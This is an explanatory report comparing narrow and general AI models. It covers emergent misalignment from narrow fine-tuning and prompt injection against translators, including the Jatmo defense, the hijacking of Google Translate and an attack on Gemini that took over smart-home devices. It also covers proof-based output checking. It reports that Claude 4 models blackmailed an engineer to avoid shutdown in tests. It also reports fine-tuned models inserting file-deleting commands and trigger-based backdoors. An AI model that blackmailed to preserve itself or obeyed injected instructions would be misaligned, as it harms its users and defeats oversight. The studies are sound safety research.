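| Classify | 52 → 91 | 23 → 43 | 80 → 91 |

Llama became willing to translate almost anything but still refused every request to write something harmful. GPT-4o-mini had refused almost no translation requests to begin with, and Gemini's apparent improvement on translation amounts to three requests out of 49. All three models answered fewer of the harmful code requests than before but classified harmful material more readily. Training on code weakened Llama's refusals more, and it afterward answered 90 percent of the harmful code requests and every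 harmful translation request.

In these models, the loss of refusals after translation training depended on the type of request and on how firmly the model had refused before, so translation training does not remove refusals in general. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but the problem was still present in Sasaki and colleagues' medical models in 2026.

Jan and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding safety examples to the translation data, equal to a fifth of its size. These examples all showed refusals to write harmful text, and Llama still answered 98 percent of the harmful translation requests. Training it to refuse to write harmful text had apparently not taught it to refuse to translate such text. When they instead used safety examples covering all four tasks, Llama answered 35 percent of the requests.

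### Training that changes too little

Anthropic had a similar problem with agents. Almost all of the safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This training had worked for chat, but when researchers gave the models fictional jobs with access to email, some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

To reduce misbehavior, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first generated thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an assistant passed up the chance to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Average misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the training responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

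Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

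OpenAI also found in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) that training effects faded in situations unlike the training data. Its researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. They then gave both copies the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and on one test the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better.

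Good behavior can also spread beyond the training task. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant in these conversations faces no dilemma itself and has no tools, yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the blackmail-style tests as 85 million tokens of near-copies of those tests, and better on the audits. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports training methods for ten specific failures. The benefits carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the methods had not been tuned on. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained an open model on traits such as truthfulness and saw broad improvement, but the results were much weaker in two other models.

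### What decides how far effects spread

The training data seem to matter most. Effects spread further when the examples suggest a general reason for the behavior. Insecure code suggests malice when it is given to an unsuspecting user, but not when it is given in a security class. Kutasov and colleagues' advice conversations explain the reasons for the behavior, and the quality of the conversations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehavior on the tests stayed at 19 percent.

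The proportion of bad examples also matters. According to work that Betley and colleagues cite, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. But deleting the examples that display a trait doesn't necessarily remove it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a model picked up from the older model that had written its training responses. For two of these traits, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail, they found small sets of prompts that they could drop without removing the trait. The trait did disappear when a different model wrote the responses to those prompts.

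Larger and more capable models seem more prone to emergent misalignment, at least within some families. Betley and colleagues note that another team found that rates rose with model size in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code research, also says that stronger models are more vulnerable. One possible reason is that weaker models learn the coding pattern without learning what it implies about the assistant. If so, the small models that many companies fine-tune for a single task carry less of this risk than large models.

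Narrow training can cause misaligned answers even in a model that was never trained as an assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned both the base version and the assistant version of a Qwen coding model on the insecure code, and the base model gave misaligned answers even more often. The exact rates mean little because insecure code and misaligned answers were hard to tell apart in this experiment, but the result shows that the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training. Starting a translator from a base model would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

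### Does it matter if the product only translates?

Most of the misbehavior in these experiments requires an open conversation or access to tools. A model that only translates English into Vietnamese can't urge a bored user to take drugs from the medicine cabinet, and a model can't blackmail an engineer by email if it has no email account. A narrow interface and limited access to tools block these harms even if the model's parameters would support them.

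Other harms can occur in the translation itself. A translator could produce fluent Vietnamese that changes a dose, leaves out a warning or makes one side of a dispute sound less reasonable. Betley and colleagues found a similar problem in a base model they trained on insecure code. The model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, but its output could still be harmful. In some responses, it listed harmless things it would do as ruler of the world and inserted a command that deletes every file on a computer.

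If a translator did learn to do this, it might do so most often in its permitted output. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more frequent when the required format resembled the training data, and that asking for Python produced them even in models that had seemed unaffected. Almost every input to a translator resembles its training data. They also made models that misbehaved only when the request contained a certain trigger, such as a particular word. A translator with such a flaw might translate every test text accurately and distort only texts that name a certain politician.

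There is little reason to expect any of this from training on accurate translations. The closest comparisons are the models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code or ordinary number sequences, and neither kind showed similar misalignment. If the 75 percent threshold is similar for translation, occasional mistakes in the data are also unlikely to cause misalignment. The greater danger is a dataset someone has deliberately slanted, or one with a large share of translations written by a model that is already misaligned.

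None of these experiments measured whether a misaligned model mistranslates, so they don't settle the question. Jan and colleagues recorded whether their models answered a translation request but did not check whether the translation was faithful. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on subtly harmful mistranslations in one field, such as medicine, and then have bilingual reviewers check its translations of contracts and news.

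Weakened refusals matter less in a dedicated translator than in an assistant, because a court or a content moderator may need an exact translation of a hateful message. Still, a vendor that builds a translator from an assistant should not rely on the assistant's refusals to stop misuse.

The interface also blocks harmful conversation only as long as the model keeps translating. Some users have got Google Translate to answer a question instead of translating it, and a model that does this can show any effects of its training on its behavior as an assistant.

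## When the input tries to change the task

Getting a translation model to answer a question instead of translating it is prompt injection. Resistance to such attacks is the closest thing to a direct test of narrowness, because a model that could only translate would have no other task to switch to.

### Two causes, and a way to remove both

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed et al., 2023) traces prompt injection to two causes. The first is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. An application that summarizes customer reviews joins the developer's instruction and the reviews into one long text, and the model has no reliable way to tell where the instruction ends. Developers can add labels, but models don't always respect them. The second cause is instruction tuning, which can lead a model to also obey a request that somebody has put in a review.

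Databases had a similar weakness because programs used to paste visitors' text directly into database commands. The standard fix is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models normally take a single text, with no separate place for data.

Jatmo, short for "jack of all trades, master of one", copies the database remedy. If M is a general model, P the developer's instruction and D the data, an ordinary application computes

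output = M(P + D)

where the plus sign means joining the two texts. Jatmo computes

output = F(D)

where F is a base model fine-tuned on the one task that P describes. F never receives a written instruction, so everything in its input is data. It has also had no instruction tuning.

To build F, the researchers collected sample inputs, had a general model write the outputs, and fine-tuned the base model on the pairs, a simple form of distillation. The general model is itself open to injection, but it received only harmless inputs. GPT-3.5 wrote the outputs in the main tests, and 400 examples per task were enough. For tasks without a collection of inputs, GPT-4 could generate them. Models trained on 800 generated inputs, all based on a single real one, reached 96 percent of GPT-3.5's quality.

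Piet and colleagues tested seven tasks. They attacked each model with 13 injections, ten from a public collection and three that they wrote for the task, and placed each injection at three positions in the input. Every injection was an instruction to drop the task and print a fixed text. An attack counted as successful only if the model printed that text and nothing else. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack at the position where it worked best.

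| Task | Quality of the Jatmo model compared with GPT-3.5 | Best attack on GPT-3.5 | Best attack on the Jatmo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing computer code | 2% lower | 98% | 0% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 2% lower | 100% | 0% |
| Summarizing product reviews | Same | 100% | 2% |
| Translating English into French | 1% lower | 100% | 0% |
| Summarizing news | Same | 100% | 1% |
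| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89% | 0% |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 1% lower | 100% | 0% |

The quality figures for the four writing tasks may be too high, since GPT-3.5 graded the outputs of models that had learned to imitate it. The other three tasks had correct answers to compare the outputs with.

Piet and colleagues report that attack success fell from 87 percent to less than 0.5 percent. They also report that only 2 of 23,400 attacked inputs, less than 0.01 percent, succeeded against a Jatmo model. These results are averaged differently. The first averages the success rates of the most effective of the 13 attacks for each task and position. This gives 87 percent for GPT-3.5, which is lower than most of the figures above because one position worked less well than the others, and about 0.15 percent for the Jatmo models. The second pools strong and weak attacks, with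 39 variants tried on 100 inputs for each of six tasks. Piet and colleagues give no pooled figure for GPT-3.5, so 87 percent should be compared with "less than 0.5 percent" and not with 2 in 23,400. The count of two also seems slightly too low, because both successes were in product reviews and the 1 percent success rate for news implies at least one more.

The strict definition of success excluded a few partial successes. When the researchers read the news model's outputs, they found only four among 3,900 in which the planted text appeared alongside a summary or some nonsense. A bigger weakness of the test is that they chose the ten public attacks for how well they worked on GPT-3.5, while an attacker who wanted to hijack a Jatmo model would look for attacks that work on Jatmo models.

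### The retest

In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) ran a tougher test. They fine-tuned three small base models to summarize product reviews, using 1,500 examples with summaries written by GPT-3.5. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was already instruction-tuned, on the same examples. Then they attacked all four models with an automated tool that generates and recombines many variants of an injection. They used 72 prompts to try to add a word to the summary and 72 to try to make the model give the date.

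| Model before fine-tuning | Parameters | Overlap with the reference summaries (0 to 1) | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, base | 0.5 billion | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, base | 7 billion | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, base | 4 billion | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 175 billion, according to Suri and McCrae | 0.88 | 100% |

All four models had now learned the same task from the same examples, yet every attack worked on one model and most failed on the other three. A model's training history may therefore matter more than its present task. Piet and colleagues had predicted this, advising against applying their method to instruction-tuned models because they would already be able to interpret many other tasks.

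However, other differences between the models could have contributed to this result. GPT-3.5 is listed as 25 times the size of the largest base model, and Suri and McCrae had to train it through OpenAI's service, while they trained the others with a method that leaves the original parameters frozen. A better experiment would fine-tune the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model in the same way, then attack both.

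The 10 to 25 percent for the base models also can't be compared directly with Jatmo's 0.5 percent. Suri and McCrae counted an attack as successful if the unwanted word appeared at the end of an otherwise normal summary, which Piet and colleagues would have counted as a failed attack. Their test for the date looked for anything resembling a date or certain keywords, so a model that copied part of the injected text could have counted as hijacked. Even so, the retest makes it hard to call such models immune, as the *Jatmo* paper did.

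### Why a base model obeys at all

Jatmo assumes that a model without instruction tuning can't follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give good reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned base models on one narrow kind of text at a time, such as poems or recipes, and then gave them all kinds of ordinary requests. An AI judge compared each answer with one from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Two equally good models would each win half the time.

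The Llama 2 base model won 2.4 percent of these comparisons without further training, 22.9 percent after training only on poems, and 23.7 percent after training only on school mathematics problems. The trained models wrote biographies and recipes when asked, although nobody had trained them to. Results were similar for an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. The exception was models trained on records of chess games, which answered almost every request with a chess game.

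Bringing out this ability seems to take very little. Hewitt and colleagues got Llama 2 to win 24.4 percent of the time without further training by adjusting its word probabilities with three simple handwritten rules. They conclude that a base model already contains a mapping from requests to suitable answers, and that many kinds of fine-tuning reveal it by accident.

This conflicts less with Jatmo's results than it might seem, because the requests in these experiments arrived on their own, whereas an injection arrives in the middle of a product review or a news article. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the mathematics model kept to its trained style when a request closely resembled its training problems, and otherwise behaved more like a general assistant. A narrow model may therefore be least reliable on strange inputs, which an attacker is free to supply. This fits Suri and McCrae's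 account of their successful attacks, many of which contained material quite unlike a product review.

The premise is probably weaker now than in 2023, because developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone releasing a model fine-tuned for one task to test it as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Does better work mean weaker resistance?

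Suri and McCrae read their results as a trade-off between how well a model summarizes and how well it resists hijacking. The order in their table is consistent with this. If the trade-off held generally, a vendor would have to make a narrow model, such as a translator, worse at its task to make it safer.

But their measure of quality is overlap with summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote, so GPT-3.5's score of 0.88 partly shows that it writes like itself. Without GPT-3.5, the trend rests on three models that come from two families and also differ in size. And the Jatmo models were nearly as good as GPT-3.5 at seven tasks while resisting almost every attack.

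A larger comparison gives weak evidence for the opposite. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested the systems in WMT 2024, an annual translation competition. They asked each system to translate quiz questions, first plainly and then with five kinds of injection that tried to make it answer the question. GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The attack figures below are simple averages over the five kinds.

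| Type of system | Translated, no attack | Translated, under attack | Answered, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 93% | 64% | 21% |
| Commercial online translators | 91% | 66% | 17% |
| Other competition entries | 62% | 25% | 20% |

Without attacks, the first three groups translated about equally well. Under attack, the two specialized groups kept translating more often than the general models did, even though the fine-tuned models were mostly smaller. Specialization therefore helped without lowering translation quality, but it was far from complete protection. Even the commercial translators failed to translate about a third of the attacked inputs. In many of those failures, the output was neither a translation nor an answer, so an attack can ruin a translation without taking control of it.

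Across all the systems, those that produced better ordinary translations were slightly harder to hijack. Each extra BLEU point was associated with an attack success rate about 0.16 percentage points lower. Translation quality accounted for only 14 percent of the variation, and the combined measure of attack success is noisy, registering 27 percent even when there is no attack. The correlation is too weak to show that quality protects a translation system, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that quality makes a system more vulnerable.

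Larger models aren't consistently harder to divert either. In their earlier *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and Miceli-Barone found that the largest GPT-3 models were easier to divert than medium-sized ones when translating English into German or French. Two later OpenAI models of the same size reversed the trend. Llama 2 mostly improved with size when given one example translation. Models were also more likely to answer a question instead of translating it when the question was in English, possibly because they had seen much more English in training.

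### Google Translate in February 2026

The best-known case in a real product is Google Translate, which hundreds of millions of people could open in a browser. Google switched Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. A Tumblr user then found that text in the input could make Translate answer a question instead of translating it.

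*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the tests on 7 February 2026. The translator did simple sums, named the capital of France and described what happened in Beijing in 1989. It called itself a large language model trained by Google. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered "Yes" about half the time and otherwise didn't answer the question. The Decoder reports that another user got it to give instructions for making drugs and malware.

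We can learn little about the model from its answers about consciousness. It also generated a reply to one commenter claiming to be a teacher with a family, and a description of its hair that contained an unfilled placeholder. Another commenter suggested that it was writing examples of what an answer might look like.

The behavior appeared when the author translated from any of five languages into English, but not from English into other languages. Small changes in wording stopped it. Some commenters reproduced it and others couldn't. One estimated that it worked about half the time on desktop computers and never on phones, and another could reproduce it only after turning on automatic language detection. Google may have been serving different models to different people and may have changed them during that week.

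Nobody outside Google knows which model produced the answers. The system claimed to be Gemini 1.5 Pro, but models are unreliable about their own identity, and commenters argued for several other candidates. It is also unclear whether Google fine-tuned the model for translation or only instructed a general model to translate. If Google only gave an instruction, the system was a general assistant with a narrow interface, and the case provides no evidence about narrow training. If Google did fine-tune the model, the model could still follow other instructions afterward, much as Suri and McCrae found with GPT-3.5.

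Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* and Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) both reported that switching to Translate's older "Classic" mode avoided the problem. If Classic runs a model trained only to translate, this would fit the idea that training history matters. Google had not commented publicly when Android Central published its report.

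### Defenses that delete the text

Most developers who want to stop prompt injection keep their general model and add a defense, such as training it further to ignore instructions in the data. This defense suits an assistant better than a translator, because a translator should translate everything in the text, including instructions. If a letter contains the sentence "Call this number today", the correct output is that sentence in Vietnamese.

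*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get this right. The researchers planted questions in texts and asked models to translate or edit the texts, find names in them, or count items in them. In each of the 1,168 examples, the model can execute the planted question by answering it, process it as part of the data, or omit it. The usual tests count processing and omission as equally secure, although omission damages a translation. The paper defines security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't execute the question, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't omit it.

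None of the 48 tested combinations of model, defense and settings scored high on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had 96.5 percent fidelity but only 47.8 percent security. A version with SecAlign, a defense that trains the model to prefer the developer's instruction over planted ones, had 99.3 percent security but only 71.0 percent fidelity. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2 percent security and 67.7 percent fidelity. Having a model reason at length before answering improved security by about 13 points on average but did not improve fidelity.

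Defenses with similar security scores can handle the input text very differently. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports what happened with the 574 examples that hijacked the smaller Llama 3.1. With SecAlign, the model processed 54 percent of the planted questions correctly and dropped 37 percent. With another defense, DefensiveTokens, it processed 27 percent correctly and dropped 60 percent. The security scores were 99.3 and 98.1 percent, so a buyer who saw only those would have thought the two defenses about equally good.

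Translation was among the harder tasks. Averaged over all configurations, models answered 23.7 percent of the questions planted in texts for translation, compared with 10.7 percent when they only had to list names. They translated the question without answering it 53 percent of the time. Hermon and colleagues suggest that models can't easily skip a suspicious sentence when a task requires them to process every sentence.

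Whether a system should keep or drop a doubtful passage depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose the passage is a real attack with probability α. Keeping it has an expected cost of α times the cost of a hijack, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α) times the cost of losing genuine text. Dropping is therefore better only when

α > cost of lost text / (cost of lost text + cost of a hijack)

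If losing a sentence from a translation is nine times as bad as a hijack, the translator should drop a passage only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be an attack. For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as bad as a lost sentence, and the threshold falls to 1 percent. This calculation is a simplification because it leaves out the best outcome, which is to keep the text and not obey it.

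A narrow system has an advantage here that has little to do with what the model has learned. The maker of a general assistant has to choose one defense for translation, summaries and payments, and no single threshold suits them all. The maker of a translator knows that every sentence in the input should be translated and can train the model to do that. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to process planted text rather than omit it, and to omit it rather than execute it. The share of planted text it omitted in translation, counting and name-finding fell from 17.7 to 9.2 percent, and it executed none. In editing, which the training hadn't covered, omissions fell from 53.5 to 16.8 percent.

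Omissions would be serious in the hospital because discharge instructions consist largely of commands, such as when to take a medicine and when to come back. A translator that drops sentences because they look like instructions could leave out what the parents need to know, and the remaining Vietnamese would still read smoothly.

### A hijacked translator and a hijacked assistant

The harm from a successful injection depends on who planted it and what the system can access. In the Google Translate tests, users attacked their own sessions. They could get answers that the product wasn't supposed to give, but those answers appeared only on their own screens.

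The more serious case is a third party who plants text in a document that somebody else will translate. They could make the translator change a phone number, insert a false statement or leave out a warning, and the reader would have no reason to suspect anything. On a translated web page, every visitor might see the same false text. The LessWrong post describes this as potentially more important than the chat behavior but includes no tests of web pages or documents. Even then, a translator with no tools can only return bad text, which does harm once a person or other software uses it.

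An assistant can act directly on a user's devices and data. ETtoday's *Gemini語音助理爆安全漏洞！智慧家庭設備恐輕易被遠端操控* (2026) describes an attack that SafeBreach, a security company, demonstrated on Google's Gemini assistant. Hostile text in an incoming message could lead the assistant to operate smart-home devices or change the user's contacts. Gemini was supposed to ask for permission first, but the attack tricked users into approving something other than what they thought. SafeBreach reported the flaw in August 2025, and Google mitigated it that November.

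Estimates of how often such attacks work vary widely. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents with tools, reports an average success rate of 19.6 percent across the models tested. In 252 tool-use scenarios that Hermon and colleagues adapted from an older test, three leading models never called the attacker's tool, though they often lost part of the text they should have used. Those attacks were fixed in advance, but a determined attacker would adapt them.

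So a good assistant might well resist injection better than a cheap translator, but it wouldn't necessarily be the safer choice for the hospital, because a hijacked assistant could send out the child's record before anyone noticed. A hijacked translator could give the parents a wrong dose, which may be just as dangerous, but a reviewer who reads both languages might catch the error before the page leaves the hospital.

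## What makes an output checkable

A reviewer who reads both languages can catch a wrong dose in a translated leaflet, but such reviewers are scarce and sometimes miss errors. For some other kinds of output, a short program can check the answer and guarantee mathematically that it is correct, even if it came from a faulty program or a hijacked model.

### Program checking

Programmers have traditionally gained confidence in a program by proving it correct for every input, which is hard, or by testing it on some inputs, which guarantees nothing about the rest. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) proposed checking each answer as the program produces it. In a later grant summary on Grantome, researchers called this approach a "healthy compromise" because it gives precise guarantees about an answer without a proof that the whole program is correct.

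Blum and Kannan's kind of checker receives a program P and an input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker almost always accepts its answer for x.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker almost always rejects it.

The checker should also be much faster than P. Otherwise it could simply solve the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake. These conditions don't depend on how P works, so P could be a neural network that nobody understands.

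Checking is easier still if the program supplies evidence along with its answer. Kurt Mehlhorn, a computer scientist, calls programs that do this certifying algorithms. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can split its pupils into two classes so that no two pupils who fight are in the same class. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn explains how a certifying program handles the general version of this problem. For the school, it would back up a yes with a division into two classes, which anyone can compare with the list of fights. It would back up a no with a ring of an odd number of pupils, each of whom fights with the next. If Ana fights with Ben, Ben with Carla and Carla with Ana, no division into two classes can separate them all.

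Evidence that an output is correct, called a witness, can be very short. A program that finds the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 might return 6 with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Division confirms that 6 goes into both numbers. The equation shows that any number dividing both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6. Mehlhorn traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi's way of checking multiplication, and says that he and Stefan Näher were the first to build a large software library around it, in 1995.

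Many useful answers have no short proof that they are correct. For example, a chess program usually can't prove that a move is best without showing its replies to an enormous number of possible continuations.

### Freivalds' test

Matrix multiplication is easy to check even without a witness. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get each entry in the product of two matrices A and B, one multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds up the results. For matrices with n rows and n columns, this schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications.

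Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check a claimed product C in 1977. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones, and compares

A × (B × r) with C × r

If C is the true product, the two sides always match. If they differ, C is wrong.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose a program returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

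| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The checker therefore catches this error half the time. It catches any other error at least as often, in matrices of any size. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. Let s be the entry of r that multiplies d. The checker misses the error only if D × r is all zeros. Changing s from 0 to 1, with the rest of r fixed, changes the entry of D × r in d's row by d. That entry can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values of s, so the chance of a miss is at most one half.

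With a fresh r each round, a wrong product passes all k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

One round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3n² multiplications of numbers. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checkable proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result implies that, for large enough matrices, checking a product takes fewer operations than any possible way of computing it by ordinary arithmetic. Many researchers had expected the best possible method to need only slightly more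 than n² operations for large matrices, which would have made multiplying nearly as fast as checking.

However, "large enough" here means an n of about 200 million. The proof gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which exceeds the number needed for twenty rounds of checking only when n reaches that size. For n = 10,000, the minimum is half a billion, fewer than the twenty rounds take. For matrices of ordinary size, checking takes less computation than multiplying because the multiplication methods people use need far more operations than the theoretical minimum.

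The checker must choose r after it receives C. A program that was given r = (1, 0) in advance could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass.

### Proofs checked by computer

The closest equivalent among language model outputs is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib, because new proofs can build on the large body of checked mathematics there.

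One could prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n and rewriting their sum, 2m + 2n, as 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

Hallucination is much less of a problem when a proof checker verifies the output. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

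Checking a long proof can still take a lot of computing. Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean code to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, ran out of memory trying to compile them. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Such flaws warrant some caution, but a more common difficulty is working out what a valid proof has established.

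### What the proof is about

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement is the one its author had in mind.

Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

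A more dangerous mistake is to make the statement too easy to prove. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers, and the proof takes one line.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. But even when a manuscript has Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper's stated result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

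Lean also checked only part of two later results. OpenAI's manuscript on matrix multiplication allows algorithms to divide, but the checked version doesn't. Maier explains that this matters little for the exponent, but the exact minimum of n^(9/4)/2 is outside what Lean checked. In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a public build report shows that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. OpenAI also claims in the manuscripts that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the accepted proof doesn't cover.

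A person who knows Lean can usually compare the formal statement with the paper quickly, but some statements depend on very long definitions. Another company, Axiom, has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Buzzard estimated that the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that the proof works.

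Software has the same problem in a more practical form. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, short programs that call a library with random data to see if it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how it turned these tests into theorems:

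1. Software compiled each library and its fuzz test into one program.
2. It combined this program with a formal model of the processor and operating system, and generated the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the new version.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

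The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. But a fuzz test usually calls the library in one fixed way, so the proof covers only that way of using it. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, almost none of which a person needs to read.

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads data in pieces. If a program has 64 bytes of data and requests 40, the library returns the first 40, leaving 24. If the program then requests 40 more, the library should return only those 24. Instead, it compares the request with the original 64, allows it, and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. The fuzz test for this library reads only once, so it cannot trigger the bug. The proof that the test never crashes is correct, yet an ordinary program can crash the library or leak data by reading twice.

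One solution is to write broader tests that can make any permitted sequence of calls. Such tests have been released for 29 libraries, but most of the proofs have been left as a challenge for others because reasoning about sequences of any length is much harder.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Google DeepMind's verification of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. The proof rests on about 26,000 unproved lines that people have to trust, including the description of what Signal should do. People may still have to review those lines, which are about 1/250 the length of the proof, because a mistake in them could make a valid proof misleading.

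Narrowness can make outputs easier to check, because a program built for one task needs only one specification, which its developer can review carefully. But some narrow tasks, such as Vietnamese translation, have no exact specification because nobody has formally defined what counts as correct.

### The arithmetic of imperfect checkers

Without an exact specification, a checker will accept some wrong outputs (misses) and reject some correct ones (false alarms).

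Suppose 2 percent of a translator's outputs are wrong, and a checker catches 90 percent of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and the checker catches 180 of them. It also rejects 490 of the 9,800 right ones. It therefore accepts 9,330 outputs, of which 20, or about 0.2 percent, are wrong. Of its 670 rejections, 73 percent are false alarms.

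In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the checker misses, and a the share of right outputs that it rejects, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

The table compares this checker with a weaker one, and with the same checker used on a much worse translator. The last column uses the Seattle hospital study's 92 percent error rate for machine translations into Somali.

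| Out of 10,000 outputs | 2% wrong, 90% of errors caught | 2% wrong, 50% of errors caught | 92% wrong, 90% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 100 | 920 |
| Right outputs rejected | 490 | 490 | 40 |
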